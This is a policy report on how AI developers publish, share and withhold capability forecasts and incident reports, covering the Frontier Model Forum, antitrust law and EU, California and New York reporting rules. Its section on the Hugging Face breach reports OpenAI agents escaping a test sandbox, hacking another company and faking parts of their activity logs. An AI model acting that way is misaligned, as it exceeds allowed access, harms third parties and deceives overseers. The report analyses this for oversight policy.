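Some people worry that developers publish too many forecasts, because exciting predictions attract investors, customers and recruits. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. The next month his company xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. A bold forecast can help a company raise money long before anyone can check it, though the timing here doesn't prove anything about Musk's motives.

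Claims about the present can have the same effect, because people extrapolate from them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic published the figure and said the true effect was probably somewhat lower, but still found the overall claim plausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI was speeding up staff's work by a factor of about 1.55. It adds that well-informed Anthropic employees would probably put the factor closer to 1.5 than to 4. If so, a few careful interviews would have given a better picture of what the company knew than the published poll did.

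Promotion can't explain everything that developers publish. In June, Anthropic argued that a slower pace would be good for the world, and in August it said that risks had risen. A company would probably not say either in an advertisement. Talk of danger can still impress investors, because a dangerous product is presumably a powerful one. Information that only makes a company look careless is better evidence of sincerity, and Anthropic's reports contain some.

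Anthropic's June essay revealed little that a rival could have used to predict its next model. Its main forecast extends measurements that METR had already published, so any rival could have made the same forecast. Its internal figures, such as the share of code that Claude writes, described the present. The essay therefore contradicts the market models less than it first appears to. Those models suggested that developers competing on capacity would keep quiet about the general trend.

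Developers could be publishing too many broad, hopeful claims about capability and too few estimates of the chance that next year's model will cause a serious accident. The hopeful claims are easy to make and can bring in money. A risk estimate would bring in no money and might help someone sue the developer.

Even biased forecasts are useful if people know the bias. If a company's predictions usually come true six months late, readers can add six months to the next one. To do this, they need a record of past forecasts that were precise enough to mark right or wrong, and a forecast that something "could be close" is too vague for that.

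### Redactions and unpublished research

AI companies don't publish all the research that could inform forecasts. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Some staff said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT to avoid seeming hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that it routinely publishes research on security flaws.

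Counts of published papers are only indirect evidence of what is missing. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use them. They may do little research on those problems, or they may keep it private because it shows how their products fail.

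Redactions are easier to study, because a careful company marks them. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but the company promises to disclose each cut and to try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full version. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) said it had cut commercially sensitive text where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. This is close to the test for whether developers share too little, except that the company that stood to lose from disclosure also judged the public benefit. Anthropic partly addressed this by showing METR all the redacted text and asking whether the cuts were appropriate.

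Reviewers with private access can also improve what the public gets. METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR wrote in an updated review (2026) that it expected them to appear in the public version. Competitors and the public would then see better arguments without seeing the private evidence.

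When a company's public documents contain no forecast, a reader can't tell whether the company is hiding one, has shared one privately or has never made one. A redaction would at least show that something had been removed. METR found capability forecasts inside Anthropic that outsiders had not seen, so at least some unpublished forecasts exist. Others may be in a regulator's files or in confidential messages between developers. Anthropic's failed buffer predictions show that even a company that takes forecasting seriously may not have made a forecast.

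## What developers exchange with each other

Developers also exchange information in private, mostly through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They warn each other about attacks, weaknesses in their models and attempts to copy those models. In September 2026, three of the largest developers were planning a joint standards body. No public evidence suggests that any developer gives its rivals forecasts of what its next models will do.

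### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks, especially from cyber attacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

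- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members may describe who is attacking and how.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

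The Forum spent about a year agreeing on the scope with its members' experts and lawyers. Meanwhile, it tried simpler briefings based on what members published. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum notified researchers at the other companies.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information, and they may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A member that learns of a dangerous capability in a rival's model may use the information to design a better test but not to plan a product. This rule must be hard to enforce, because people can't forget what they have learned when they move to other work.

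In February 2026 the Forum published *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which covers the first year of sharing. The Forum said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that it had used some of this material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It did not say how many reports members had shared, or break them down by member or category. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but did not describe any of them.

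Outsiders can't tell whether all six of the Forum's members contribute reports or one or two supply most of them. The US government's cyber-threat programme publishes annual counts, which showed that it depended on a single company. The Forum could publish similar counts without revealing the reports' contents.

The Forum also wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from legally required incident reporting, in which it plays no part. It warns that companies will share less if telling each other about a problem means they must also tell a regulator. It thinks most near misses are better reported through voluntary channels.

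### Expected or observed capabilities

Capabilities of concern are the only category that might include forecasts. The Forum's announcement refers to "capability advances", but its definition covers capabilities with "the potential to cause large-scale harm to society". "Potential" describes the harm, so the definition most naturally refers to capabilities that some model already has. The published terms don't prohibit a member from warning the others about a capability it only expects. But none of the nine permitted uses mentions preparing for future models. The closest is informing a company's internal safety policies.

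If a member shares an observation early enough, it can serve as a forecast for other developers. When a developer finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and tells its rivals, they have good reason to expect the same ability in their own next models and, soon, in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. The Forum hasn't said whether members share such findings before or after release.

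The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, made the case for forecasting to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. He argued that the cyber capabilities of the latest models continued a long trend and should not have surprised anyone (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos Preview.

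That forecast came from researchers who had published their method, not from the Forum's members. Meserole may have had confidential forecasts that he couldn't cite, so his citing an outside one is weak evidence that members don't share any. He also said that policymakers knew relatively little about where cyber capabilities were heading. A pooled forecast from six leading developers would have helped with that, but he recommended strengthening existing channels and clarifying the law.

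### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) first reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* gives a fuller account. The copying method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but the American companies accuse Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of using it on their models without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in the exchange, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

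Sharing warnings about unauthorised distillation protects developers' own revenue. US officials have estimated that such distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source familiar with the findings. Such a warning also reveals little about the sender's plans, because it describes someone else's behaviour.

Suppose a cheap imitation takes 10 in profit from each of three developers, whichever of them it copied. If a warning from one developer lowers the copier's chance of success by ten percentage points, each developer gains 1 on average. The sender ignores the 2 that the others gain, but it will still share if doing so costs it less than 1. Sharing a capability forecast usually brings the sender no such gain and can cost it much more. The case therefore fits the prediction that developers share when a rival's loss is also their own,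 but it gives little reason to expect them to share forecasts.

Even this exchange has been limited. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Useful evidence might include details of suspicious accounts, the sources of their traffic and patterns in their behaviour. A company that looks only at its own records could miss a campaign spread across several companies.

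If fear of antitrust law can prevent an exchange that might save billions of dollars, it could easily prevent one that earns the sharer nothing. But the companies want clearer legal protection, so they have a reason to emphasise this fear. Distrust between rivals may also discourage sharing.

### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the findings. A rival's tests can catch failures that a developer didn't think to look for. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, faults the companies for testing only models they had already released. The results could improve later models but came too late to affect the release of these.

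Letting a rival test an unreleased model would give earlier warning, but it would also tell the rival more about the developer's next product than any written forecast could. The think tank ICLE cites an argument that antitrust concerns may keep unreleased models out of such exercises, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain their absence equally well. A neutral tester could avoid both problems by examining several companies' unreleased models and telling each company only about its own.

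### An exchange for incidents and near misses

In August 2026 a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance of more than 120 technology organisations brought together by the chipmaker Nvidia, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence, and SAFE would work with them to analyse the reports. It could then publish tests, detection rules and guidance for everyone to use. No single company would control its findings.

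SAFE would be open to many more organisations than the Forum, and its scope explicitly includes near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks near-miss reports would be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. He adds that such behaviour often has no simple fix, so the usual system for reporting software flaws, which leads to a patch, doesn't suit it.

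The principles call for "timely" notification of affected organisations but set no deadline. They leave existing legal duties in place and offer no protection from penalties or lawsuits. A private body can promise confidentiality, but only governments can waive a penalty, as the US aviation regulator does for pilots who report their mistakes. Without such a waiver, developers may keep their most embarrassing near misses to themselves. SAFE is still a proposal, and it covers past failures, not forecasts.

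### Plans for a standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had meanwhile begun discussing an industry standards body. Their working group had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The talks became public in September, just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow down and to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

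Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The comparison is a little generous, since brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them, and a government agency supervises it.

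According to 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises.

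Common reporting rules would be useful even if SAFA did nothing else, because incident counts can't be pooled until companies agree on what counts as an incident. The functions reported so far don't include forecasts, but these could easily be added. A developer could give an accredited auditor its forecast before training a model, and the auditor could later check the forecast against the result.

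The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It had not settled the membership rules either. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

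On 29 September the three companies, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Their commitments included meeting regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. These meetings give them another place to exchange information, but the accord does not require them to share forecasts or incident reports. By early October the three companies had not announced SAFA's launch.

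### Why plans are riskier to share than incidents

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

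According to ProMarket, the Justice Department holds that an exchange of information can break the law by itself, even if it doesn't lead to explicit price-fixing. The legal risk depends largely on what rivals could do with the information. If one developer tells another that its next model is coming in March, the other can postpone a price cut or its own release until then. A report that an agent escaped from a test environment last month gives them little to coordinate on. Felstead therefore treats release dates and pricing plans as sensitive, and thinks that sharing incident reports or testing each other's models is unlikely to raise serious concerns.

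For the same reason, forecasts about the whole field are safer to exchange than a developer's forecast of its own next model, which can come close to revealing the release date. Developers would lower the legal risk further if they sent forecasts only to an independent aggregator.

Agreements to pause development are riskier still, because a pause restricts output. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and similar models, and the other developers hear about the failure and pause too. The legal risk depends on how they arrange this:

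| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of them finds a danger | Considerable, and a court might find it automatically illegal |
| Each developer promises a shared auditor that it will pause | Still substantial, but easier to defend |
| The law requires a pause | None |

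Sharing warnings is the safer part of the scheme. Developers could tell each other about a dangerous capability and then each decide alone what to do, but a company that expects its rivals to carry on may not stop.

OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To know when the promise applies, OpenAI would need a good forecast of a rival's progress, and the rival has the best information for making one. Felstead warns that carrying out the promise might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

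Anthropic also said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. Verifying a coordinated slowdown would require each company to let someone check what it was training, which is more sharing than any existing channel provides.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Felstead concludes that most safety collaboration would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but that legal uncertainty deters companies anyway. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose an antitrust case would cost a developer 200 times what it gains from sharing a safety finding. Sharing stops being worthwhile once the chance of a case exceeds 0.5%, so a company's lawyers could easily advise against sharing even if they believe it is legal.

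In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew guidelines from 2000 that presumed most collaborations were lawful if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues for restoring the presumption and notes that the agencies had also withdrawn healthcare guidance on information sharing that other industries had relied on. Restoring the presumption would probably not help the leading AI developers, because their combined market share is likely to be much larger than 20%.

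Other legal protections are a poor fit. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months. A 1993 law reduces the legal risk of joint research, but it covers only work under a contract and excludes exchanges about prices, marketing or distribution that the research doesn't reasonably require. Felstead suggests extending that law to cover pauses for safety, and favours a new exemption for sharing information about AI risks, similar to the one for cyber threats.

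In September, Amodei asked the US government to consider an exemption for safety cooperation, according to the Greek news site Infocom. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need one to coordinate on safety, and compared their work to safety cooperation between airlines (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

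Amodei and Lehane may have had different activities in mind. Writing common standards is probably lawful without an exemption, while an agreement to slow down, which Amodei also wanted, might not be. Lehane also had a reason to sound confident, because OpenAI had already been working with its rivals for several weeks and asking for an exemption would have cast doubt on those talks.

Members of Congress introduced a bipartisan bill in July 2026 that would settle part of the question. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information, or coordinate delays, to deal with six kinds of risk. These include theft of models by China, help with making weapons, and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. To be protected, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. It would also have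 to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors advised the sponsors on it.

The bill would probably cover a warning that next year's models may help people make chemical weapons. It would less clearly cover a forecast of when AI will automate research, because that forecast also helps with business planning and a company might struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose. Claims Journal reports that the sponsors' text is now part of an annual defence bill, but that Congress is unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of 2026.

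### The objection that cooperation protects the leaders

Rules that the largest developers write together may favor them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued in September that their calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set standards for everyone else. Some people in the industry have the same worry about SAFA, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, on the opinion blog AI Central, the FTC's chairman has publicly called the companies' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors. If so, Lehane seems to have less reason to be confident about antitrust law, which the FTC helps enforce.

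Private exchanges can also put outsiders at a disadvantage, even without any rules. ProMarket makes this argument about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to a model that can find security flaws. Participants can secure their systems before their rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar problem, because SpaceXAI and all the smaller developers are outside it. Keeping warnings about new jailbreaks within the group also makes the public less safe, because attackers can turn to a company that hasn't heard about them. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

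The objection is strongest for standards that are expensive to meet and for forecasts that only members see. Six companies that knew when the whole field expected a breakthrough could order chips and hire staff before anyone else. Publishing the pooled forecast would remove most of that advantage. It would also let members benefit without contributing, but the chip roadmaps lasted more than two decades despite allowing this. The objection is much weaker for urgent warnings about attacks, as long as outsiders receive them too.

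| Channel | What developers share | With whom | Does it look forward? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Six members | Possibly, but the terms don't mention forecasts | No |
| Exchange on model copying | Signs of attempts to copy models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through the Forum | No | No, though OpenAI confirmed taking part |
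| Cross-tests in 2025 | Safety test results for released models | OpenAI, Anthropic and the public | No | Partly, because the models were public |
| SAFE (proposed) | Security incidents and near misses | Participants, with published guidance for everyone | No | Partly, if it publishes its tests |
| SAFA (planned) | Incident reports and audit results | Undecided | Not in the reported plans | Perhaps, through accredited auditors |
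| Meetings under the White House accord | Standards and best practices | Six signatories | Not required | No |

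## Forecasts and incident reports owed to governments

Developers mostly leave forecasts out of what they share privately, but the EU asks for them. Companies that sign its code of practice must estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk and give the estimate to a regulator. American state laws mainly cover harm that has already happened. Their reporting thresholds are so high that California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

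### The EU's forecasting duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce large-scale, or "systemic", risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can voluntarily sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Independent experts led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake wrote its safety chapter.

A signatory divides each major risk into tiers based on measurable model capabilities, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers", so the Code explicitly allows developers to pool their forecasts.

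Suppose a company's best model is in the second of three tiers for cyber attacks. The company could forecast a 20% chance of reaching the third tier within six months and a 60% chance within 18 months, if its new data centre opens on time. Or it could write "one to three years" and add a few general assumptions. The Code permits answers in either form, but a government can plan much better with the first.

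The duty is about when a company will *have* such a model, not when it will sell one, so it seems to cover models that a company keeps for its own use. The Code also asks for other information about the future, most of it in a report on each model:

| What the signatory provides | How far ahead | Form |
|---|---|---|
| When it will pass the highest risk tier reached so far | Until that happens | Dates or probabilities, with reasons |
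| How it plans to develop the model further | Six months | General description |
| How its more advanced models may differ | Not stated | General description |
| What could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable | As far as it can reasonably foresee | Description |
| The probability and severity of harm | Not stated | Numbers or words |

The requirement in the last row is the closest to an incident-risk forecast, and it demands the least precision. A signatory may describe a harm as "unlikely" without saying over what period. In the EU, signatories therefore have a fairly specific duty to forecast capabilities and a much looser one to forecast accidents.

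### Who sees the estimates

Signatories must show their unredacted safety framework, including the estimates, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must do so within five business days of approving the framework internally. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets. Under the Code, the office will also treat companies' statements about their plans as subject to change, so a company that forecasts reaching the tier in 2028 but reaches it in 2027 has not broken a promise.

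The public can expect much less. A signatory has to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information, and the date of a company's next big advance is among the most sensitive. Rivals have no right to see the estimates either.

Confidentiality removes much of the competitive disadvantage of forecasting, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether an estimate was careful or came true. The Code doesn't require companies to score their old estimates, but they must list the changes in every update, so the AI Office could compare successive versions and score the estimates itself.

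### A pooled forecast twice a year

The AI Office and the companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce. On 27 March 2026 the Taskforce discussed a possible exercise in which developers would answer the same questions twice a year, with the answers anonymised and aggregated. Signatories asked how often they would have to answer and how the exercise would relate to compliance.

The common questions may be the most useful part of this plan. Each company defines its own risk tiers, so one company's date for reaching "Tier 3" can't be averaged with another's. If every developer instead estimated when a model would first complete the same list of hacking tasks, their forecasts would be about the same event.

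Surveys twice a year seem reasonable given how fast the field has been moving. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, as METR's measurements suggested, it will grow nearly threefold between half-yearly surveys and eightfold between annual ones. An annual survey would save work, but it would often be out of date.

The Code allows signatories to use pooled estimates but doesn't require it, so they can comply without joining the pool. Joining alone probably wouldn't be enough to comply, because a company must still say when its own models will pass the next tier. But it could start from the pooled result, which would save it some work and give it a small private reason to take part.

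That convenience could make the forecasts worse. If every company bases its estimate on the last pooled figure, the next round will largely repeat it, and the answers will look more certain than they are. The AI Office could reduce this by collecting each round's answers before releasing the previous result, though companies would then wait six months for each result.

Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a repeated survey. Suppose five developers expect to wait 24 months on average for some capability. A sixth joins the next round, and the average falls to 22. If the others haven't changed their answers, anyone can work out that the newcomer said 12 months. Publishing a median or a rough range, or adding random noise, would reveal less.

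The Taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes discussions of copyright, monitoring models after release, and "marginal-risk" clauses, but doesn't mention the forecasting exercise. A marginal-risk clause lets a company go ahead with a more capable model because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones anyway. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A company that relies on one needs to know what its rivals are about to do, and a pooled forecast would be better evidence of that than rumour.

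### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, is both the company's public summary under the EU Code and its safety framework under Californian law. It sets out three tiers for each of three risks: cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model in the lowest cyber tier offers roughly what an attacker could find in public, or technical help with known methods. A second-tier model lets small groups automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A third-tier model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

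The framework doesn't estimate when OpenAI will reach a higher tier or state which tiers the company's current models are in. For a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, it calls OpenAI's approach exploratory and describes no tiers, so there are no dates to estimate.

OpenAI may have given the AI Office estimates that it left out of the public version, as the Code allows. The duty to make such estimates is hard to overlook, since a template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

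A company may also have no higher tier left to forecast. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's model Astra had reached a critical threshold, at which it might carry out sophisticated cyber attacks on its own. That threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, an older company policy that OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach. The threshold may not match the third cyber tier exactly. If it does, Astra is already in the highest published tier, and the Code would require OpenAI to define a fourth.

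### What California and New York require

American states have focused on incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

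- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

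The EU Code has more triggers, and some have shorter deadlines. The New York details come from Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Only if it is a critical safety incident | Only if it is a critical safety incident |
| Serious cyber breach | 5 days | Only if it is a critical safety incident | Only if it is a critical safety incident |
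| A death | 10 days | Only if it is a critical safety incident | Only if it is a critical safety incident |
| Critical safety incident | No such category | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Critical safety incident with imminent danger to life | No such category | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risk from internal use of models | Part of the wider risk assessment | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Summary every three months |

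An incident report in California can be very short, with only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether internal use of a model was involved. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Reports under the EU Code should also cover the chain of events, the harm and the company's response, followed later by an analysis of the root cause.

The summaries of risk from internal use come closest to a forecast, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" one. They could be valuable, since developers use their most capable models internally first. But California asks for a summary of "any assessment" a developer has made, without requiring a probability, a time period or a particular method. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on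 a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to assess less. California reduces this incentive somewhat by requiring large developers to publish how they assess risks from internal use and to follow what they publish.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. An honest, reasonable forecast that turns out wrong should therefore not violate the law, though the developer could still be liable in a lawsuit by investors or victims.

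### What happens to the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives both incident reports and summaries of internal risk through a confidential portal, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Neither is open to public-records requests. According to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, the office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. That clause doesn't mention the summaries, and the law requires the office to limit access to them to people with a specific need to know.

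New York's law lets officials share the summaries with other agencies, including the state attorney general. Sharing makes a leak a little more likely, but it could also get a warning to someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena argue that restrictions on sharing waste the most useful information. A state emergency office can do little about a model that threatens national security, but the federal government might be able to respond.

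Neither state has to tell the public about individual incidents. California must send lawmakers an anonymised report each year, and the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028. Because there are so few developers and the threshold is so high, these reports may contain almost nothing for years.

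### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The first three kinds of critical safety incident all require serious harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt in the breach, so the only kind that might apply is deception. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three conditions, and a developer has to report an incident only if it meets all three.

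The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR has since found that some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so this condition looks easier to meet now than when Snow testified.

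The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company, so the exclusion for such tests probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

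The hardest condition to meet is that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that the damage was limited, far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. Someone could reply that agents which escape a test, attack a stranger and falsify their logs have shown the behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Both readings are reasonable because the law sets no threshold for how much the risk must increase.

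The threshold is also somewhat circular. A developer owes a report only if a model was deceptive or a catastrophe has become more likely, but a regulator may need a full account of the incident to judge whether either is true. In practice, the company makes that judgment first, using evidence that only it has.

The EU's Code, by contrast, lists serious cyber breaches as a separate trigger for reporting and doesn't require an injury. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill. After the breach, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

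### Whether developers comply

The text of a statute does not show whether developers deliver what they owe, or how good it is. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality adds to the uncertainty. If the emergency office has received no report from a developer, the developer may have had no reportable incident, misjudged one, or hidden one.

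Duties to publish are easier to check. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because, he said, the law essentially requires companies only to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. The claim remains an allegation, but outsiders could make it only because the relevant documents were public. They couldn't tell whether a company had left a timeline estimate out of what it sent to EU regulators.

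Penalties are also small compared with the sums involved in frontier AI. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer thought that reporting an incident would cost it $20 million in lost business, even a guaranteed $3 million fine would not persuade it to report, though the embarrassment of being caught might.

### Proposals to widen incident reporting

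In September, Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI, a research organisation, argued that neither the state laws nor the EU Code would reliably lead the industry to learn from incidents. It recommends that governments:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses;
4. make it easier to trace an AI agent to whoever is running it;
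5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan and carry out repairs, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The EU Code already does some of this. It covers a model's whole life, including development, and signatories must keep incident records for at least five years. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a weaker version of the sixth recommendation. However, the Code doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

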